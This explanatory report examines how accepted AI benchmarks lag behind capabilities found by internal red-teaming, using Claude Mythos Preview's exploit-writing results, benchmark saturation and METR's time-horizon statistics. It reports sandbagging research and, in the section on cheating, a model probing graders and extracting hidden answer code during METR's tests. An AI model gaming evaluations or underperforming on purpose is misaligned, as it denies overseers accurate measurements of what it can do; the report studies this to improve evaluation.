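# The lag between official AI evaluation standards and capabilities found by internal red-teaming

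## Benchmarks, standards and red-teaming explained

AI developers, governments and independent testers test new AI models to find out what they can do, and the results help determine who may use the models and under what safeguards. Some of these tests, and some rules about testing, are official, in that people expect developers to follow them. Official tests and rules take time to write and agree on, and meanwhile a developer's own experts can discover abilities that no accepted test measures. The evaluation lag is the time between a developer's first evidence of an ability and the use of an accepted test that measures it.

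Two models from the US developer Anthropic show such a gap. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, both scored 100% on Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles. The same month, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described a test in which Anthropic's security staff set both models to attack known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit (code that uses a flaw to take control of a program) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. The tie on Cybench may be less exact than it looks. The website AI World credited Opus 4.6 with about 100% only when it had 30 tries at each puzzle, and Anthropic, which had corrected some grading errors, warned that its numbers might not match earlier ones. Either way, nobody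 could have predicted the Firefox results from the Cybench scores.

### The basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which people use to compare models. Cybench, for example, consists of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from four hacking competitions, in which the player has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic used 35 of them, gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at each, and reported the share of attempts that succeeded. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) explains the value of fixed tasks with MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits from 1998. When one team reported 95% accuracy on it and another 98%, everybody knew what the numbers meant. But fixed tasks do not get harder as models improve, so once the best models all score near the maximum, the benchmark no longer separates them. Researchers call this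 saturation.

Internal red-teaming is open-ended testing by a developer's own staff or contractors, who look for dangerous abilities or failures without a fixed task list. The Firefox experiment grew out of this kind of work. While working with Mozilla, the browser's maker, to find and patch flaws, Anthropic's staff noticed that Opus 4.6 could hardly ever exploit the flaws it found. They later turned the exercise into a fixed test, with 50 categories of crash, five trials for each, and a score of 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how much control the model gained. Red-teaming often supplies the material for a later benchmark, so the two methods overlap. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, automated benchmarks run quickly but often give a limited view of a model, whereas expert red-teaming needs more people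 and time but can probe complicated scenarios more deeply.

(The word has a narrower use as well. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, applies "red-team testing" to adversarial attempts to find a system's vulnerabilities, such as checks on whether it refuses harmful requests.)

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. It can raise a model's score from zero to above zero. ExploitBench, a benchmark from spring 2026, contains 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine inside the Chrome browser. To reach its top tier, a model has to run code of its own choosing in the engine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that only Mythos Preview reached that tier under the standard set-up. One other model on the leaderboard reached it, on 2 of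 the 41 flaws, but only inside a proprietary scaffold, which is custom software that surrounds a model and feeds it tools and instructions.

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than without it, so measuring it directly takes people as well as a model. Two results from biology, both in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, point in different directions. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But when 153 people attempted the work in a laboratory, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to how many completed the multistage procedure. (With 153 participants, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.)

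Because such trials are slow, testers often use a proxy instead. The data company Scale AI and the US government's testing centre built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, partly to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The best models answered about 67% correctly. Testers can use that figure to compare models, but estimating what a novice could do with one requires a further step.

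A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The same model would have a shorter horizon at a higher success rate. METR, a US non-profit that tests frontier models, publishes the best-known series of these measurements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, has applied the same idea to hacking. CSIS notes that AISI reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber task models can complete on their own had been doubling every few months.

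A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger safeguards apply. One typical threshold is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Because such thresholds are described in words, someone has to decide which test results would show that a model had reached one. Much of the trouble with outdated tests starts with that decision.

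### Four kinds of official standard

People use "official standard" for things that differ a good deal in who controls them.

A customary benchmark is treated as official only because people are used to it. No rule requires developers to report a Cybench score, for example, but readers have come to expect one. The benchmark's creators can correct or extend the tasks, and any developer can stop using them. In April 2026, Anthropic was already considering whether to keep reporting capture-the-flag results. Getting everyone to switch together is harder, because comparisons with older models depend on the old test.

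A developer defines its threshold in its own safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The company writes the threshold before testing the model, chooses the relevant tests, and can change both.

Government guidance is advice from a public body. One example is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sought comments until March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as a step towards practices that testers would adopt voluntarily. NIST can revise such a document on its own authority, though it normally publishes a draft and waits for comments. The draft came from NIST's testing centre, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. NIST's *Center for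 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the renamed centre as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and the leader of unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security.

This kind of guidance has so far focused on benchmarks. NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NAAIMES excluded red-team testing and the evaluation of AI agents from its best-practice document, and referred readers elsewhere for agents. Agents produced the Firefox exploits in an exploratory project, which is the kind of testing these two documents cover least.

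A formal standard comes from a recognised standards organisation, and a legal standard has the force of law. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, which vote on its texts. CEN-CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together, writes standards that can support EU legislation, including the AI Act. A developer can send experts to ISO or CEN-CENELEC committees, but it cannot change a text alone. Only a legislature, or a regulator it has empowered, can change a legal requirement. In general, a developer can replace a customary benchmark in its next set of published results, but changing a formal or legal standard requires many parties to agree.

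### The argument from failed tests

Tests of dangerous abilities came to matter for release decisions because of a simple argument. Lawrence Chan of METR told the newsletter Transformer that AI companies were implicitly relying on low benchmark scores to justify safety; Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of a model that does badly on a biology quiz and so, presumably, could not help anyone make a bioweapon. Written out, the argument runs:

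1. The model fails the test.
2. A model with the dangerous ability would pass the test.
3. Therefore the model lacks the ability.
4. A model that lacks the ability is acceptable to release, as far as that danger goes.

Using a test result this way is called ruling out. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which assumes that the test measures the ability that matters (coverage) and that the testers have brought out what the model can do (adequate elicitation).

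Some arithmetic shows how much depends on them. Take the odds that a model has the ability, as they stood before the test. A failed test multiplies those odds by

P(fail | has the ability) / P(fail | lacks the ability).

The bottom term is close to 1 for a hard test. If the test covers the ability well and the testers worked hard, a capable model might fail only 5% of the time, so a failure divides the odds that the model has the ability by 20. If the test covers the ability poorly, or the testers used a poor scaffold, a capable model might fail half the time, and a failure with the same score only halves the odds.

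A benchmark is a sample of tasks. NIST's guidance separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, because the two may differ and need different calculations, as ExecutiveGov reported in February 2026. A larger sample would help with that, but not if the whole population of questions were the wrong one, as when a quiz tests knowledge and the danger lies in laboratory skill. Abilities that look manageable separately can also be dangerous in combination, according to Grey and Segerie, and the number of combinations grows too fast for anyone to test them all.

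The elicitation assumption is hard to check from outside. An outside partner that tested an early version of Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that the model could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control environment. But its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on the amount of text it could process, so the results were only a lower bound and the failure rules out little. A model might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Grey and Segerie cite research in which models could be made to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their scores on general ones. Testers also have only days or weeks, whereas users have as long as the model remains available, so how much testing effort is adequate depends on what users will try after release.

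Grey and Segerie conclude that a test can confirm an ability but cannot prove its absence. They seem right about absence, but their claim about confirmation seems slightly too strong, because a model may pass by remembering a published solution. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues moved to previously undiscovered flaws.

Developers have more careful versions of the argument than the biology quiz. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three:

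- A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe enough to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant benchmarks, the developer infers that it poses no more risk. This suits weaker models, and it gives little help with a model that is stronger than everything before it.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think a would-be attacker lacks, such as wet-lab technique. It depends on the experts having picked the right skill.
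- A threat simulation has people carry out a substantial part of a harmful project, using harmless stand-ins where necessary, with and without the model. It needs fewer guesses about which skill matters, but takes far more time and money.

All three can help rule out harm only while the model does poorly. If it does well, step 1 is false and the argument fails. The model might still be harmless, as Transformer points out, but the developer needs a different reason for thinking so.

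### Five stages of the lag

Five things have to happen between the first evidence that a model has an ability and the point when somebody acts on an accepted test for it. Most of them can be dated for the ability to write exploits.

1. Discovery: the developer's staff see evidence of the ability. In March 2026 Anthropic was still describing Opus 4.6 as much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Over the following weeks its researchers found that Mythos Preview could do both.
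2. Disclosure: the developer tells outsiders. Anthropic published its findings on April 7, although it withheld the details of most of the flaws because their owners had not yet fixed them.
3. Construction: somebody writes a test that is hard enough. In April no public exploit benchmark was, according to Cheng and colleagues. By May 22 they could report results on ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, and on ExploitGym, a set of 898 patched flaws from a group of universities led by Berkeley.
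4. Adoption: developers and outside evaluators begin to run the test and report it as a matter of course. By September 2026 Anthropic was including both benchmarks in the system card, or published safety report, for its newer models.
5. Use in a decision: a developer or government relies on the result when it chooses whether to release a model, restrict it or require safeguards.

The third stage took only about six weeks from disclosure, helped by special circumstances. ExploitGym extended an earlier benchmark by the same team, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google contributed to it, and Anthropic ran its own models on both tests. A biology test that needs human volunteers and laboratory time could hardly move that quickly. The September system card is also weak evidence of adoption, because it came from the company that first found the capability.

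The stages need not finish in order. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April based on its own testing and that of its outside partners, before it had any results from the new benchmarks. A developer can act on its own evidence, but a regulator or customer who wants a public test to confirm the finding has to wait for the later stages.

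## How a fixed test loses its power to rule a capability out

Failing a test rules out a capability only if a model with that capability would have passed. That can be true when the test is published and false a year later, even if the questions stay the same. Models may improve until they pass, or the test may turn out to have too few hard tasks to support a conclusion. Testers sometimes find that they were measuring a related ability instead. Answers also leak into training data, and some models cheat.

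### Top models reach the ceiling

Once a model passes a test, its score no longer supports any argument that the model lacks the ability. Cybench has reached this point for hacking. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, tried to measure how common this is. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept the text-only benchmarks used in at least five reports and added others from widely cited papers and targeted searches, for a total of 60.

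They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and also close to the highest score that anyone can expect on it. If the scores merely bunch together, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still pull away from the rest. Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

SE = √[ s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m ]

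R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the statistical noise in the gap between the two scores. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small compared with that noise. The effective number of questions, m, is the square root of the actual number of questions, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 95% and 93%. Then m is 20, the noise is about 7.5 percentage points, and the index is 0.93. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

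The square root has a large effect, though. With m at the full 400, the noise in the example shrinks to 1.7 points and the index falls to 0.24, which the paper would class as low. The same change across the paper's whole sample left the benchmarks in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same band. So the ranking seems to depend less on m than the count of 29 does.

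The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which every model does equally badly can get a high value. Ranking models is different from ruling out an ability. If all the leading models score 20% on a hard test, the test can't rank them, but their failures may still be reassuring. If one model scores 80% and another 90%, the test ranks them well but doesn't rule out the ability in either. The number of benchmarks that can no longer rule out an ability could therefore be larger or smaller than 29.

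The study also looked for design choices that help a benchmark last.

| Property | What Akhtar and colleagues found | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old had saturated, against 54.5% of those over five years old | The trend is not statistically significant taken alone |
| Number of questions | Larger benchmarks had saturated less | The index itself depends on the number of questions |
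| Expert-written questions | Less saturation at comparable ages | Expert-written and crowdsourced sets differ in age |
| Private questions | No clear difference | Only 4 of the 60 were private |
| Open-ended answers | No meaningful difference from multiple choice and similar formats | Age does not explain this result, since the two groups are similarly old |
| Several languages | Less saturation in the raw figures | These benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |

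Age and size remained the most consistent predictors in a statistical model that included all the properties. But part of the size effect follows from how the index is defined, because more questions mean less noise in the formula, which lowers the index for the same gap between scores. The finding that keeping questions private does not help seems weaker than the paper suggests, because four benchmarks are too few to establish it.

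People sometimes keep using a benchmark after it stops working. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that by 2023 RealToxicityPrompts, a test of whether models produce abusive text, could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT, yet it was still in wide use after 2024. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a case study of CORE-Bench, shows that researchers can still use a saturated benchmark to compare the efficiency and reliability of AI agents, but neither property helps to show that a model cannot do something.

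### The hardest questions carry the information

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper, offer a simple mathematical account of how a benchmark wears out. They write a model's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise / B

where B is the benchmark's validity. As B falls, the noise grows, and the score carries less information about the model. B is a sum over all the questions, each with a weight, and a question contributes

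φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty, c is the capability of the best current models, and z measures, from 0 to 1, how far the question has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ has a single peak at zero, so a question contributes most when its difficulty matches the best models' capability. Questions far from that level contribute little because models either all get them right or all get them wrong.

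Suppose a benchmark has five questions of difficulty 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with equal weights and no leaks, and let φ(x) be exp(−x²). When the best models are at level 3, B is 1.77. At level 5, where they match the hardest question, B is still 1.39. At level 7, B is 0.02 and the noise is almost a hundred times what it was at level 3. With a curve of this shape, a benchmark works fairly well until models overtake its hardest questions, and then it fails quickly.

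Much of this follows directly from the assumptions. If φ has one peak, the information must move towards harder questions as models improve. The statistical model also puts difficulty and capability on a single scale, whereas real AI models solve some problems that experts find hard and fail some that experts find easy. And it concerns telling models apart, but a question that every model fails can be the most valuable one for ruling out a dangerous capability, provided that a model with that capability would get it right.

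The paper's assumption about cost seems more useful. It is that the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, because few people can write questions at the level of the best models. The paper supports this with data on what experts earn through micro1, a platform that supplies such people. The data can show that expert judgment is scarce, but not how steeply the cost of a question rises with its difficulty.

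### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's suite of tasks for measuring time horizons has the same problem, which METR has documented in unusual detail. The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which timed skilled people on software and research tasks. The current suite has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

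For each model METR fits a curve to the results. In a March 2026 note on its statistical methods, METR (2026) gives a formula that can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for a task and p(t) is the model's chance of success. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely, and it gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. To get a confidence interval, it draws families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, refits the curve, and repeats this many times to see how much h moves.

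For Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes. The upper end of the 95% interval was about 60 hours.

The interval is wide because h is the task length at which the model starts to fail more often than it succeeds, and the suite contains few tasks longer than that. METR's figures imply that Opus 4.6 succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes, which makes the slope β roughly 0.6. With that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete 46% of 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 60-hour horizon should complete 69%. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. On five 16-hour tasks, the two models would average 2.3 and 3.4 successes, a difference of about one task.

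METR runs each task several times, but repeated runs add less information than new tasks would. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's results page, reports that on tasks near its time horizon, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Running those tasks again would have told METR very little.

The test has so few long tasks that results on short ones can shift the fitted curve. The March note recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon after changing every failure on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the model's record was now strictly better. The original failures on easy tasks had made the curve slope gently, and a gentle curve takes longer to fall to 50%. METR had also just corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered recent models'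 horizons by up to 20%. Most of the alternative methods in the note gave lower values for recent models, though generally within the published intervals.

Long tasks are scarce partly because a person has to complete them to measure how long they take. When it released the current suite in January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The other 26 had estimated times, which are rough. The March note suggests that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest estimates are probably shorter than estimated, since tasks whose lengths were overestimated tend to end up at the top of the list.

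The suite's original purpose also explains the shortage. In a January note on the method's limits, one of its main authors, writing for METR (2026), said that the most important result was the long-run rate of improvement and that the exact horizon of a particular model mattered less. Because building and timing tasks was so expensive, the team did only enough work to establish that rate. A six-year trend can hold despite large errors in the estimates for single models, but deciding whether one new model has crossed a threshold requires accuracy at the top of the range, which the suite was not designed to provide.

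### What five failures can exclude

Suppose a model fails all five of the hardest tasks on a test. This looks reassuring, but a small calculation shows how little it excludes. If the model's true success rate on tasks of that kind is p, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it fails all five is (1 − p)⁵. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this result is

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

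If a model fails all five tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If it completes one of the five, that upper limit rises to about 66%. To rule out a success rate above 10%, testers must see the model fail all of 29 independent tasks, since 0.9 to the power of 29 is just under 0.05.

Whether 10% would be low enough depends on the danger. Someone who wants a working exploit can let a model try many times and discard the failures, so a low success rate may be enough. To rule out a success rate of 1%, testers would need 299 tasks without a success. The January note gives almost the same figure for the opposite problem, measuring the length of task that a model completes 99% of the time. That would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, because a smaller test could easily miss the kind the model fails.

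All these numbers are calculated as if task results were independent, but real benchmarks often contain groups of similar tasks. METR's 228 tasks belong to about 80 families. A model that fails one task because it lacks a skill will probably fail others in the same family, so 29 failures from a few families would rule out less than the formula implies.

### Measuring a neighbouring ability

Adding tasks to a test does not help if they all measure a poor proxy for the ability that worries testers. While models are weak, a proxy may not matter much, since a model that fails an easy related task will probably fail the real one. Proxies become riskier as models get good at some things and stay bad at others. According to METR's January note, models' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen than on software tasks, partly because of poor perception.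 A model could do badly on a hacking test that required it to click through a graphical interface and still be able to write exploits from a command line.

Poor elicitation can also hide an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one type of flaw, buffer overflows. With better scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts.

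Barnett and Thiergart conclude, as Grey and Segerie do, that tests cannot prove a model lacks an ability. They allow a partial exception for misuse by people, where testers only need to find more of what the model can do than attackers will.

### Answers leak into training data

If test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, the model may recall answers it could not have worked out. Leaks raise scores, so they rarely make a capable model look incapable. But a test rules out a capability when a model fails it, and leaks turn failures into passes. Scores on a leaked test reach the ceiling early, and then nobody can tell whether a model passed because it has the dangerous ability or because it recalled the answers.

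*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* compares the scores of 66 older models on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, with those of 72 newer models on its successor, MMLU-Pro. The newer models scored markedly higher even though their exam was harder. They may have known more, or some answers may have leaked, and average scores can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper calls for developers to publish their models' answers to every question so that others can check.

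METR could make such a check on its own suite because it keeps about 85% of the tasks private. For most models, removing the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%, but for Opus 4.6 the horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks that are all public. METR thinks the scores are legitimate, and the evidence seems to favour that view, although the pattern would also fit a leak. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign of memorisation. Opus 4.6 was also unusually good at other optimisation tasks like those in RE-Bench. If the scores are legitimate, the drop is another effect of small numbers, since a handful of tasks moved the estimate by almost five hours.

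### Cheating makes the scoring rule decide

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. On some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

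METR then had to decide how to score those attempts, and the decision determined the result.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Every row has a flaw. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. When METR left these attempts out, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so another tester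 might have got different numbers.

METR did not regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. For this it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The conclusion may well be correct. But it no longer rests on the model having failed METR's tasks, and an argument from the trend is weakest for a model that departs from the trend, which is the kind of model that testers most need to catch. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that it changed none of its conclusions as a result.)

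### Can harder tests solve the problem?

Testers can fix this for a while by writing harder tests. METR's January update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one.

In a progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. On May 8, 99 days after announcing the suite, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The update had been relatively easy because all 73 added tasks came from HCAST, an existing collection of software tasks, and only had to pass METR's quality checks. Another extension would need longer tasks that nobody has written yet.

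A rough formula shows what those tasks would gain. Suppose that the longest tasks in a planned suite are k times the best model's current horizon, that horizons double every D days, and that the suite takes T days to build. Then it remains hard, after completion, for about

D × log₂(k) − T

days. METR's January data put the doubling time at 131 days if the trend starts in 2023, and at 89 days if it starts in 2024. Take tasks eight times as long as the current horizon and a building time of six months. With the slower trend the suite would remain hard for about seven months after completion, and with the faster one for less than three. (The formula is generous, because a suite stops giving precise answers before models reach its longest tasks.)

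Doubling the length of every task extends this period by only one doubling time, or three to four months, and it doubles the hours that skilled people must spend doing the tasks to establish how long they take. Money may not be the main limit, since a rich developer or a government could afford this for some years and could hire many people to work on different tasks at once. But timing month-long tasks takes at least a month, however many people work on them, and the models keep improving in the meantime.

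## What Anthropic's internal testing of Claude Mythos Preview showed that benchmarks did not

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model had saturated nearly all of the company's own cyber tests and the outside ones it knew of.

Cybench was among them. AI World credited Opus 4.6 with 100% on it only over 30 tries, but the system card compares the models by pass@1, the share of individual attempts that succeed. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 350 of its attempts. The older models made 30 attempts at each puzzle. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card's cyber chapter, Anthropic's chart gives 1.00 for Opus 4.6, 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 therefore seems to have tied with Mythos Preview, at least to two decimal places.

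Another public benchmark, CyberGym, did separate the two models. In each of its 1,507 tasks, a model reads a short description of a known flaw in real software and has to trigger the flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% and Opus 4.6 on 67%. Someone who had only these two benchmarks would have expected Mythos Preview to be a somewhat better hacker than Opus 4.6.

### Nearly every Firefox exploit used the same two flaws

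To get full marks in the Firefox test, a model had to copy a secret file, which it could do only by running code of its own choosing. Mythos Preview did this in 181 of 250 trials (72.4%) and gained partial control in another 29, according to Carlini and colleagues. Opus 4.6 gained at least partial control in 15.2%. It had fully succeeded twice in several hundred attempts during Anthropic's earlier work with Mozilla, before the test had its final form. The 2 and the 181 therefore have different denominators, but the difference between them is far too large for that to matter.

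A more serious qualification is that almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, wherever the run had started. Anthropic gave the model the whole collection of crashes in every trial, and part of the task was to choose a promising one. When Anthropic removed those two flaws and reran the test, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, but its full success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 used one, unreliably.

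Four against one is a much smaller gap than 181 against 2, and which comparison is fairer depends on the question. An attacker needs only one working exploit, so it matters a great deal that Mythos Preview could pick out the best flaws and exploit them almost every time. But the trials were nearly all repeats of two cases, so the 181 is weak evidence of how many flaws the model could exploit in another program.

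Anthropic later ran a test that handles this problem better. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models 18 recent security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and counted how many of the underlying flaws each could exploit. Mythos Preview exploited eight, compared with two for the newer Claude Opus 4.8 and one for Opus 4.6. They also tested models on 21 flaws in the core of Windows, without source code. Only Mythos Preview gained full control of the system, which it did through eight of the flaws.

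The Firefox tests also left out the sandbox that normally keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The models attacked the JavaScript engine on its own, but an attacker who wanted to take over somebody's machine would also have had to get through the sandbox.

### Ten takeovers in 7,000 attempts

Anthropic's other internal test used projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds unexpected input to open-source software to find bugs. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand of these projects, with one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points. It grades the worst crash the model can cause on a scale from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, complete control over what the program does next.

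| Worst crash | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10, all on different, fully patched programs |

Mythos Preview did a little over twice as well as its predecessors at the bottom of the scale, and at the top it achieved a result that they had not.

Ten successes in 7,000 attempts is about one in 700, and a test of ordinary size could easily have missed an ability that rare. Testers need 299 tasks to rule out a success rate of 1%, and a model that succeeds once in 700 attempts would fail all 299 about 65% of the time. The testers would then correctly conclude that its success rate was below 1%, but they would miss an ability that produced ten takeovers in Anthropic's 7,000 attempts. Developers are better placed to find such abilities because they can run their own models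 thousands of times before anybody else has access.

### Why Anthropic turned to undiscovered flaws

All the flaws in the Firefox test were known, as are those in most benchmarks, so a model may simply recall how to exploit them. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit known flaws in the Linux kernel, it referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases.

For several weeks, a small team at Anthropic had Mythos Preview look for unreported software flaws, because the model could not have memorised them. The team put each program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet, and used a prompt of about a paragraph to ask the model to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and another copy read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones. Professional reviewers checked the most serious reports before Anthropic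 sent them to the software's owners.

Carlini and colleagues reported that the model had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system famous for its security. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, costing just under $20,000 in total, found that flaw and several dozen others. The model could also exploit many of the flaws it found. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete exploit the next morning. But in one program for running virtual machines, the model found a serious flaw that it could not turn into a working exploit.

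The claim that attracted the most attention, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Anthropic projected from these results to the unreviewed reports. But it had sent reviewers the reports that looked most serious, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

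Outsiders could check little of this in April, because the owners had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. It instead published cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from its unpublished reports. When Anthropic releases a report, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the company already had that document in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues admit, outsiders cannot use the hash to verify what the document contains.

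Testing a model on undiscovered flaws avoids the memorisation problem, but the results are hard to compare between models. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so there is no total to score the model against, and once the owners fix what it finds, the next model faces a different test. Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere the company looked, but did not report what that model would have found with the same number of runs as Mythos Preview. The search for new flaws is therefore good evidence that Mythos Preview was very capable, but much weaker evidence of how much more capable it was than Opus 4.6.

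### ExploitBench: the pass mark decides the size of the gap

Measuring that distance in public had to wait for the two harder benchmarks of May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures in stages how far a model gets towards a full exploit. The model gets a version of the V8 JavaScript engine with a known flaw, together with the fix, and has 300 turns to get as far as it can. V8's normal defences stay on. Automatic checks test for 16 separate capabilities, grouped in five tiers. They use new random values each time, so a model cannot pass by claiming a success or reusing an old answer. Each model had three runs at each of the 41 flaws, and the table counts the flaws on which its runs reached each stage.

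| Model | Reached the flawed code | Triggered the flaw | Gained some control inside V8's sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
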